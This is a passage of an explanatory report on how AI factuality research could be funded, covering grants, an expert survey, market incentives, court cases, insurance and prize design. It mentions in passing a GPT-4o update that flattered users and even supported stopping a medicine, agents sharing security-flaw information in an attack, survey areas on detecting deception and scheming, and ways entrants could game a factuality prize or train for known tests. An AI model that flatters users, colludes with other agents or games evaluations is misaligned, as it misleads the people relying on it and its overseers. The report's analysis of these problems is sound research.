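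Harm to outsiders is a reason to fund research on errors that customers don't notice or aren't hurt by. The argument doesn't apply to a coding assistant whose mistakes break the customer's own program, because that customer will complain or leave. Such harm is also a better argument for legal liability than for grants. A grant can pay for a method that keeps a model from making up criminal records, but a company that bears none of the harm has little reason to adopt the method if it makes the product slower or more expensive.

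Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about their products' failures, since publishing them may put customers off. This affects independent tests, comparisons between companies and public records of failures more than it affects internal testing, which helps companies fix errors. Similarly, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) note in *Expert Survey* that a developer may gain from understating a model's dangerous abilities to satisfy regulators. With factual questions, the temptation is instead to overstate the model's accuracy. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-4o got most SimpleQA questions wrong, and a company's rivals are free to test its models.

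### What four organisations ask for

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds such research. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, it argues that companies have stronger reasons to improve capabilities and products than to pay for basic safety science, especially when the benefits are widely spread or distant. It calls advances in this science a global public good. Leading AI companies currently do most of the safety research on the largest models, and Schmidt Sciences thinks academics could contribute much more.

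Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar argument in asking Congress to fund "assurance science", the research needed to find, measure and manage the risks of AI systems, including hallucination. It says companies neglect this work because of competition, personal rivalries among executives, geopolitical pressure and uncertain returns. It adds that the research is exceptionally hard because developers cannot inspect a model line by line as they can ordinary software. But difficulty alone doesn't show that companies will underinvest. Capability research is also difficult, and companies spend billions on it because they expect to profit if it works.

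*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that predates the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, proposes a consortium led by two federal agencies, the NSF and DARPA, the latter of which funds research for the military. The government would pay for staff, companies would contribute access to models, computing credits and engineers, and universities would supply researchers. The memo lists hallucination among the flaws of current systems, but its three research priorities are understanding the abilities that emerge as models grow, securing AI hardware, and preparing for large numbers of AI agents.

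*Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, by Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relies less on the public-good argument. Reynolds wants specialists to build the tests for their own subjects. Scholars of international relations, for example, would help test whether a model can write a sound intelligence report. He wants the government to pay, but he worries that government agencies, like AI firms, would shape tests to suit their own interests. CSIS has built a benchmark of this kind on foreign policy decisions, so it would be a natural candidate for the money. Of the four proposals, this one bears most closely on factuality, because a specialist can catch a plausible error that a general reader would miss.

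| Organisation | Who would pay | What for | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Itself | Research on understanding, measuring and controlling the most advanced models (2026 call) | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and possibly more, per project over one to three years |
| Schmidt Sciences | Itself | Interpretability methods that detect deception and make models more truthful (2026 pilot) | $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years |
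| Federation of American Scientists | Federal agencies | A fellowship for early-career researchers and managers of small, fast grants | About $40 million a year, or $5–10 million for a pilot |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federal agencies | Assurance and security research in general | 5–10% of existing AI research funds |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Congress | Assurance research, including ambitious long shots | None named |
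| CSIS | Federal government | Benchmarks built by domain experts, and incentives for firms to involve them | None named |

Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* as a start. U.S. Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced the bill in December 2025. It would have the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions in interpretability and in resistance to attacks. It would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In May 2026, AIP's page on the bill listed no action since its introduction.

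The interpretability pilot is the only item in the table that names truthfulness as a goal, and it covers only part of factuality. Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour to include statements that the model "knows" to be false and claims made with misleading confidence. A model that repeats a wrong birthday it learned from its training text says something false but is not being deceptive in this sense. The call also excludes projects that only improve the accuracy of a model's reasoning.

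### The 2025 survey of experts

O'Brien and colleagues tried to find out which research would do the most good per dollar. They listed 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, roughly half were academics, most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits, and only one worked mainly for a government.

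Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each statement.

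The table gives the top five areas and some that bear on factuality or interpretability. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for knowledge useful in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
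| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 35 | Measuring a model's uncertainty | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 |
| 39 | Revealing what a model knows but does not report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
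| 60 | Finding the features and circuits inside a model | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 66 | Building document retrieval into pretraining | 2.60 (5) | 3.75 (4) | 9.75 |

No area on the list had factuality or hallucination in its name. The closest were uncertainty, at 35th, and retrieval during pretraining, at 66th. Retrieval ranked low because respondents doubted its importance, though they gave it the same tractability score as uncertainty. The definition of importance may explain much of that doubt, since a wrong birthday or an invented book title will not cause 100 deaths. A funder who cares about the total harm from many small errors could reasonably value this research more highly.

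Interpretability topics ranked from 13th to 60th. Respondents agreed closely that checking whether interpretability methods work was worth funding, but disagreed strongly about funding the search for features and circuits, which supplies many of those methods.

The rankings depend on very few respondents. If one of the three who rated the top area's importance had given it 4 instead of 5, the area would have come third. If one of the four who rated uncertainty had scored it a point higher on both scales, it would have tied for 19th; a point lower on both would have put it 50th. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

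In the survey, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. This is weaker evidence than the "strong signal" for funders that the researchers take it to be, because they recruited mainly people who had written papers that exemplified each area and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. Many respondents were therefore probably judging whether their own field deserved more money. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities said that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

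### Whether public money would replace company money

If a foundation spends $1 million on a way to make models check their sources, and a company cancels a similar $700,000 project in response, the grant has added only $300,000 of research. Economists call this crowding out. The risk is greatest where companies already have commercial reasons to do the work. They often do for factuality, because customers notice false answers and a chatbot that cites sources is easier to sell.

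The Federation of American Scientists largely accepts this. Its memo says that companies will fix failures that hurt their profits, such as chatbots that give bad customer service, and that public money should fund work they are unlikely to do well. One example is research on how abilities emerge in models, which is expensive and brings little immediate return. This is a sensible reply, but it leaves much of factuality research to the market. The memo's consortium also fits this reasoning poorly. To attract companies, the memo offers them government-funded researchers to work on their own deployment problems, which they have the most reason to pay to solve themselves, and lets them keep full commercial rights to the results.

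Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that research spending by the US National Institutes of Health increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. Public science can even attract private money if companies spend more to turn a discovery into a product. But biotechnology companies can patent a drug and sell it for years, whereas a rival can often copy a published method for training or testing a model within months. This precedent shows that crowding out is avoidable, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in AI.

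Public money for factuality research seems most likely to add something when it pays for independent benchmarks, studies that compare companies' products, and methods that any developer can use. Companies would still have to adopt the methods. A developer who judged models by accuracy alone would have rejected Kalai and colleagues' consistency check even if a grant had paid for it. Grants for such methods may therefore achieve little unless benchmark scoring also changes.

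### Whether outside researchers have the access they need

Outside researchers lack the leading models and large computing clusters that companies own, and a larger grant alone does not solve this. One respondent to a survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggested that funders focus on giving independent researchers and academic labs access to the newest models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised public computing, free access for poorer research groups, and tax incentives for companies that submit models to independent evaluation.

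Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees computing time, help from software engineers, and credits for using companies' models. Credits are enough for many studies of factuality, because researchers can learn a lot by asking a model questions and marking its answers. The consistency-check experiment on four leading models cost less than $3,000. But credits do not let researchers look inside closed models, so most interpretability grantees will have to study open models and hope that their findings also apply to closed ones.

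The Federation of American Scientists' consortium could go further, since companies would supply access directly. But joining would be voluntary, so a company that doesn't want to publicise its product's failures could stay out, or give researchers access only for work that is unlikely to embarrass it.

### Whether funders follow fashion

O'Brien and colleagues warn that funders may favour the most visible laboratories and currently popular approaches over more useful work that gets less attention. They offer their ranking of research directions as a remedy. But they built the list mainly from recent literature and invited mostly people who had written well-known papers to respond, so the ranking partly measures what is already popular. Respondents suggested 16 directions that the list had left out.

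Agreement among proponents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on each other's work. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites an expert consensus on priorities, and its description of hardware security repeats a sentence from the survey almost word for word. The memo and the survey both give high priority to the risks of many AI agents interacting. All six of the survey's areas on that subject ranked in the top 18, and in 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, offered up to $1 million per project for it. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents passed each other information about security flaws, suggests that the concern was justified, though the topic may also be fashionable.

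Some Schmidt Sciences rules should help keep weak work out of popular fields. It says that proposals for new benchmarks are uncompetitive without a credible argument that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In its interpretability pilot, tools must beat methods that do not look inside the model, and studies showing that ordinary training works better are welcome. In its competition on detecting deception, teams must find deceptive behaviour they have not been told about in advance. These rules help the funder judge the quality of research on a chosen topic, but not whether it chose the right topic. A researcher who wants to reduce ordinary factual mistakes in long answers would probably have to present the project as a study of deception or of measurement to fit the 2026 calls.

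## The view that customers and better models will deliver factuality

Grants for factuality research would add little if AI companies already had enough reason to do the work themselves. When a business uses AI, a false answer takes up staff time if an employee catches it, and leads to lost customers or legal claims if nobody does. Supporters of the market view expect such a business to switch to a supplier whose models make fewer errors. Rival suppliers would then have to fund factuality research to keep up.

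### The case for relying on the market

Business customers say they choose AI platforms based on accuracy. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 3,003 US managers. Among those at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy and quality of outputs very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform, the highest figure for any of 12 factors, while 52% said the same of total cost. Of the large companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 49% gave better model quality or performance as a major reason and 22% gave lower cost.

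These customers can also switch platforms. Only 27% of the largest companies run a single main platform, so many already use an alternative, and 36% told Morning Consult they might replace a main platform within a year. But "accuracy and quality of outputs" covers clear writing and working code as well as true statements. A manager may also call accuracy very important without paying more for it. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* describes many of OpenAI's business customers as staying with older models that worked well enough.

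Developers seem to believe that factuality helps sell their models. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, puts its section on factuality before the one on coding. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it claimed 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant*. The figure came from OpenAI's internal tests, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI thinks customers want than of how accurate the model is. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (November 2026) promotes a product for lawyers with results from three outside benchmarks.

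Some work that companies fund for other reasons also improves factuality, such as adding web search so that a chatbot can discuss current news. Training a model to reason in steps mainly helps with mathematics and programming, but it may also let the model correct mistakes before it replies. In the survey that eWeek covered, 54% of respondents said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, partly by improving accuracy. To the extent that factuality improves with capability, which is a separate empirical question, customers get more truthful models without asking for them.

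### How courts put a price on errors

Courts can add to the pressure from customers and competitors by making companies pay for false answers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page of the website said that passengers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88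 in damages.

Air Canada had to pay as the deployer, the company that offered the chatbot to customers. The tribunal required nothing of any outside developer that may have supplied it. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model, but the same reasoning would apply to one.

An award like this gives a deployer a rough estimate of what errors cost. If one conversation in 10,000 led to such an award, a million conversations would cost the airline about $81,000, and a chatbot with half as many errors would save it about $40,000. The real cost is probably far lower, because few passengers will spend 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars.

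Lawyers who file invented citations have paid much more. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, a defendant's lawyer filed a brief with false citations in June 2025. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He included another false citation in his reply when the judge demanded an explanation, and more in a later brief. In February 2026 the judge struck out his client's filings and entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to another defendant's lawyer, who had found and reported the false citations.

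*Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a case in which the penalties fell on the lawyer who used the AI tools and on his client, and notes that the client's likely remedy is a malpractice suit against the lawyer. Such penalties don't fall on the tools' developers, and give them a reason to improve only if lawyers respond by buying more accurate tools. A lawyer could instead keep the same tool and check its citations. Penalties can also be small. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers for invented authorities.

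Litigation is also an unusually good setting for catching errors, because opposing lawyers gain by finding them. National Law Review suggests that the October award gives them a financial reason to look. A company that asks a chatbot for a market summary has no opponent checking the figures.

Developers face more legal risk when they deploy their own models. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts because an AI-generated summary in Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A large award would give every company with a similar product a direct reason to spend on factuality. US law has long protected websites from liability for what their users post, but AI companies may get less protection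 because they help create the content, Moody's Analytics warned in a report quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

### How insurance changes the price

Insurance can replace an occasional large loss with a regular premium that depends on how error-prone a system is. An insurer that expects fewer claims from a better model can charge less to cover it, so the customer sees the value of accuracy before anything goes wrong. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can turn practices that reduce risk into industry standards.

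Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, covers companies that design or use AI models against model errors, with limits of up to $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times. Insurers often test a system before they set terms, which gives the buyer something close to an independent audit. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests models for weaknesses and refuses to cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications. Deployers can infer from a refusal that the risk is high, but it also leaves no premium that could fall as models improve in two fields where false answers can do serious harm.

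Other insurers are withdrawing cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. A deployer with that exclusion would have to pay for the loss itself if its chatbot's false instructions injured a customer. This gives it more reason to choose an accurate model, but it also loses any discount for a better model and the insurer's tests, which would help it judge accuracy.

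### Quality that buyers cannot see

The main objection to the market view is that many buyers cannot tell which model is more truthful. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarises the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the same problem with used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so a good car cannot sell for more than a bad one.

Suppose a reliable legal research tool is worth $100 a month to a law firm and an unreliable one $40. The reliable tool costs its developer $80 a month per customer, including a share of the research that made it reliable, and the unreliable one costs $30. Half the tools on sale are reliable. A firm that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, (100 + 40)/2 = $70.

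| What the law firm knows | Most it will pay for a reliable tool | Developer's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools are reliable | $100 | $20 |
| Only that half of them are | $70 | −$10 |
| Which tools passed an imperfect test | $88 | $8 |

In the middle row, the reliable developer loses money and either leaves the market or stops paying for the research. Once only unreliable tools remain, firms will pay no more than $40. The extra reliability would have been worth $60 to the customer and cost only $50 to provide, but nobody provides it because it does not raise the price.

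The last row assumes a test that every reliable tool and a quarter of unreliable ones pass. Of the tools that pass, 80% are reliable, so a tool that passes is worth an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = $88. That is enough to keep the reliable developer in business, even though the test is imperfect.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The researchers set good systems to be right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Participants who saw only the systems' names picked bad systems about as often as chance would predict. They learned after every round whether the decision had been right, but their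 estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved.

Other participants saw an accuracy label that identified two thirds of the bad systems but marked the rest as good. When three systems in ten were bad, the label raised earnings by the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct decisions in every ten. The gain was 0.8 when six were bad, and too small to distinguish from zero when nine were. Even participants who could identify the good system with certainty gave it only 58% of their decisions.

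The experiment supports the hidden-quality argument but doesn't test the best reply to it. The systems changed after every round, so participants could not return to one that had worked well for them. Prices were also fixed and there were no real sellers, so nobody could compete by improving a product.

### Why confident and agreeable answers sell

Buyers who cannot check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. Erlei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them, and explanations sometimes made this harder. Developers also collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters cannot tell that a confident answer is false, this training will reward confidence.

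In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update flattered users. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), users shared examples of it praising whatever they wrote, and one said it had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate ratings, such as the thumbs-up button, and that the model had drifted towards insincere support.

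People's ratings had therefore pushed the model towards agreeing with users. Users' complaints then helped to push it back, as the market view would predict. But users could see the flattery, and they can't complain about a wrong date they don't notice in an otherwise pleasant answer.

A later update shows that a model's tone can improve while its factuality gets worse. OpenAI's 29 October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free and Go plans, gave shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI's report showed more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. The report gave the error rates only in a chart, without figures. Most users would notice the change of tone and miss the extra errors. Customers on the Plus and Pro plans kept a different main model, so the episode is weak evidence of what business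 customers would accept.

Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told Axios in *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that chatbots could show how confident they are, but that developers have no real incentive to add this. "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption," he said. Sanders also thinks businesses should use AI twice as much, so his criticism doesn't come from opposition to the industry. OpenAI's 2026 launch claims suggest that accuracy has since gained some commercial value, but advertising fewer errors costs developers less than telling a customer that a particular answer may be wrong.

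### Repeat business and independent tests

Supporters of the market view reply that most AI customers, unlike used-car buyers, pay every month, so a supplier that disappoints them loses later payments. The strength of this incentive depends on how quickly customers discover that a product is unreliable. In the legal tools example, suppose both tools sell for $90 because firms believe both are reliable. The reliable tool earns its developer a profit of $10 a month, or $240 from a customer who stays for two years. The unreliable one earns $60 a month and reaches $240 after four months. Over two years, the reliable tool is more profitable only if firms discover the difference in less than about four months on average.

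A programmer may discover within minutes that code does not run, but a company that relies on a false market estimate may never connect it with a bad investment. Work in economics treats products with attributes that stay hidden even after use as a separate category, which *Contesting fake news* (2025) calls "label credence goods". In HFS Research's *Take 5 Report*, 59% of enterprises could detect AI failures and about four in ten could not. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that reputation is a weaker incentive for small suppliers, which have less of it to lose. Suppliers also change their models often, so good experience with last year's version is a weak guide to this year's.

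Large customers can run their own tests, but these become more expensive as models improve. Suppose a bank compares two models with error rates of 2% and 4%. On 500 questions, it should expect about 10 errors from one and 20 from the other, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference would be clear with 2,000 questions, but preparing them at ten minutes each would take more than 330 hours. A bank may think this worthwhile for a model that answers millions of customers, but a small law firm will not and needs to rely on somebody else's results.

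Independent tests have changed other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that visible hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and sent customers to the cleaner ones. They also cite health care, where public report cards led some providers to choose patients who would improve their scores. An AI developer could similarly train for a known test without making its model more truthful elsewhere. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) warns of the same problem and adds that reputation systems can entrench established companies.

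Testers also need records of what customers ask, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that sharing them could expose AI companies to liability. Without these records, outsiders can still test a model on invented questions, but they may miss the errors that matter most in use. Testing is also hard to fund. A tester that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, while one that sells its results to buyers must withhold them from people who have not paid, including many of the small customers who most need them.

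## The view that funders should pay for results

Advocates of pull funding want funders to pay for truthful AI models instead of research plans that may not lead to them. A small law firm, for example, cannot afford to find out which model makes the fewest errors, but a foundation or a government could write a test and pay only the developers whose models pass.

### How paying for results works

A prize pays a fixed sum to whoever meets a published criterion or comes closest to it. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a future product if it meets a specification. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers had to deliver usable doses to receive any of it. A procurement condition adds a requirement to something the buyer would have bought anyway, such as a ministry's chatbot,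 so it needs little extra money.

Economists generally expect pull funding, which pays for results, to work better than grants when the funder can specify and check the result but doesn't know which method will produce it. Researchers often know more than the funder about their own chances of success, and a prize lets them act on that knowledge.

Suppose ten teams each need $100,000 to try a way of halving a model's errors. Two of them have a 50% chance of success and eight have a 1% chance, but the funder cannot tell which are which. If it gives grants to two teams at random, it spends $200,000 and has about a 21% chance of success. If it offers a $300,000 prize, the eight weak teams stay out, because each can expect to win at most $3,000. The two strong teams enter, because each can expect to win about $112,500, allowing for the chance that both succeed and split the prize. There is a 75%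 chance that at least one succeeds, and the funder pays $225,000 on average.

Grant committees read proposals and so choose better than chance, which makes the real advantage of paying for results smaller. The strong teams also need $100,000 before they start. An AI company will have that money, but a university group may not.

### Prizes for capability

The largest AI contests reward capability. The ARC Prize foundation runs one on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, a solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In a human study included in the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no training could solve every task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

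ARC Prize offered $1 million for 2025, including a $700,000 grand prize for scoring at least 85% on a private set of puzzles. According to ARC Prize (2025), 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and the best scored 24%, so no one won the grand prize. The awards for top scores and papers totaled $137,500, or about $95 per team. The foundation therefore paid little for the teams' work, but nearly all of them received no prize money.

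Commercial systems outside the contest scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 but cost more to run. By the time the results came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% at about $30 per task. The contest winner spent $0.20 per task. The 2026 contest also excludes models that run on a company's own servers, because its rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, bar internet access during evaluation. The rules also require winners to publish their code and methods, and they reserve $700,000 for a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 62.7% in a test that cost $26,000. To compete for the prize, OpenAI would have to publish a model like Astra, which is worth far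 more than $700,000.

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize also requires winners to share their work. The trading firm XTX Markets launched it in November 2023 with a $10 million fund. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, $5 million will go to the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in an approved competition. Smaller progress prizes lead up to it. The first, in 2024, had a pool of $1.048 million, with $253,952 for the top five teams and the rest for a score of at least 47 out of 50. Team Numina won with 29 and received $131,072, according to ANP Persportaal's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. An NVIDIA team won the second round with 34 and received $262,144, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*. For the third round, a forum post titled *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025) listed the reward for scoring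 47 as $1,589,248. The top leaderboard score in that round was 46.

Rising scores do not show that the prizes caused the progress. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran more than 23 experiments as an entrant in the third round. His standard system used gpt-oss-120b, a free model from OpenAI, and averaged 39.3 out of 50. No change to its prompts or settings reliably raised its score, but switching to OpenAI's smaller free model lowered it by about eight points. Tufa Labs, which won the first 2026 ARC milestone prize, told ARC Prize (2026) that its gains came from better base models and the use of images, and that hand-crafted tools had made results worse. The scores therefore partly reflected the quality of models that companies had released for their own reasons.

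Humanity's Last Exam paid for harder questions instead of better systems. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, set aside $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to write questions that leading models got wrong. A question could also pass that check because its official answer was wrong, so the rule let some bad questions through. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined. A factuality prize that chose its questions this way would penalise models for some correct answers.

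### Prizes for reliability and understanding

In 2022, researchers at New York University ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in smaller prizes for important tasks on which larger language models do worse (*Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*). In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model had to write a quotation that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder". *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that the organisers also tested entries on models that contestants could not try, which made it harder to win with a quirk of one model.

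The Inverse Scaling Prize received 99 submissions and gave 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners* says the organizers withheld the grand prize because no entry revealed a robust, major problem that would matter in the long term. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $49,500 to the non-profit FAR AI to support the contest, so push funding (paying for work up front) covered a good part of this pull funding (paying for results).

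The prize produced useful evidence about the models of 2022, but several of the winning tasks soon stopped working as examples. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that the largest version of Google's PaLM reversed the trend on nearly every task, though it often still did little better than chance, and that GPT-4 scored close to 100% on another winning task. One commenter said it was unclear whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid these particular mistakes, and suggested keeping half the tasks secret in future contests.

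In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The centre offered $5,000 to $50,000 for each promising training strategy and looked for cases in which the strategy would fail. It paid $274,000 for 56 of 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem. SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety, awarded $250,000 to the makers of eight safety benchmarks in 2025. Martian, a start-up that studies the internal workings of models, has announced a $1 million interpretability prize focused on models that write code.

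| Contest | Offered | Paid | Criterion for the main award | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, 2025 | $1 million | $137,500 | At least 85% on hidden puzzles | Best score 24%; grand prize unclaimed |
| AIMO Prize, first round | $1.048 million | $131,072 to the winner | At least 47 of 50 problems | Best score 29 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 | 50 awards of $5,000 and 500 of $500 | Good questions that leading models fail | A benchmark of 2,500 questions |
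| Inverse Scaling Prize | Up to $250,000 | $55,000 | An important task on which larger models do worse | 11 third prizes; no grand prize |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | $5,000–50,000 per proposal | $274,000 | A training strategy without an obvious flaw | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | $250,000 | Judges' choice of the best safety benchmarks | Eight winning benchmarks |

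The Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench paid for tests, and the Alignment Research Center paid for ideas, so none of these contests rewarded a more truthful model. Judges had to choose the winners of all three because no program can score how important a problem is or how promising an idea is. The ARC and AIMO contests could measure success automatically. Truthfulness on short factual questions is also easier to score automatically, since an answer about a birthday or a medicine's dose is usually right or wrong. Funders don't need to know in advance whether retrieval, extra training or a consistency check will work best. A factuality prize therefore meets the economists' conditions fairly well, provided that a model cannot pass its test without being truthful.

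### A factuality prize, step by step

Suppose a foundation wants a model that answers questions about medicines truthfully. It sets 2,000 hidden questions and gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error, so answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. Entrants must answer at least 60% of the questions. Independent experts check the grading, and every system may search the same offline library and nothing else.

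An honest entrant gets 1,330 questions right and 70 wrong, and abstains on 600. It scores 1,330 − 3 × 70 = 1,120. If it guessed at those 600, it would get 120 right. The table shows how a rival with the same underlying model could beat it if the foundation left out one rule.

| Missing rule | What the rival does | Honest entrant | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Stores the published answers | 1,120 points | 2,000 points |
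| Error penalty | Guesses at the other 600 questions | 1,330 points | 1,450 points |
| Minimum answer rate, in a contest for the lowest share of wrong answers | Answers only the 100 easiest questions | 5% wrong | 0% wrong |
| Independent grading | Guesses, in a style that fools the grader | 1,120 points | 1,336 points |
| Rules on search | Looks up the other 600 on the live web and gets 540 right | 1,120 points | 1,480 points |

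**Hidden questions.** Experts should write the questions after entrants have handed in their systems, and a second expert should answer each one independently. Secrecy alone is not quite enough. ARC Prize suspects that companies' models now do well on its private puzzles partly because these resemble the public ones. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although the test harness never mentioned ARC or its colours. The answers to questions about medicines should also follow no pattern. A commenter on the Inverse Scaling results noticed that the correct answer in one winning logic task always seemed to be "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would get full marks.

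More attempts also give an entrant more chances to get a high score by luck. Nitarach's standard system scored between 34 and 42 on 21 identical runs, with an average of 39.3. He put the chance of scoring at least 42 on any one run at about 5.6%. He was allowed 42 submissions, and an entrant who submitted the unchanged system every time would have about a 91% chance of reaching that score at least once. The foundation should decide the prize on one final run with new questions, or on the average of several. Even then, chance would often move the honest entrant's score by up to about 70 points in either direction, so the foundation should not treat a lead of 20 points as proof of a better model.

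Without a penalty for errors, the guesser wins by 120 points even though it makes 550 false statements and its competitor makes 70. With a penalty of three points per false statement, the guesser scores 1,450 − 3 × 550 = −200.

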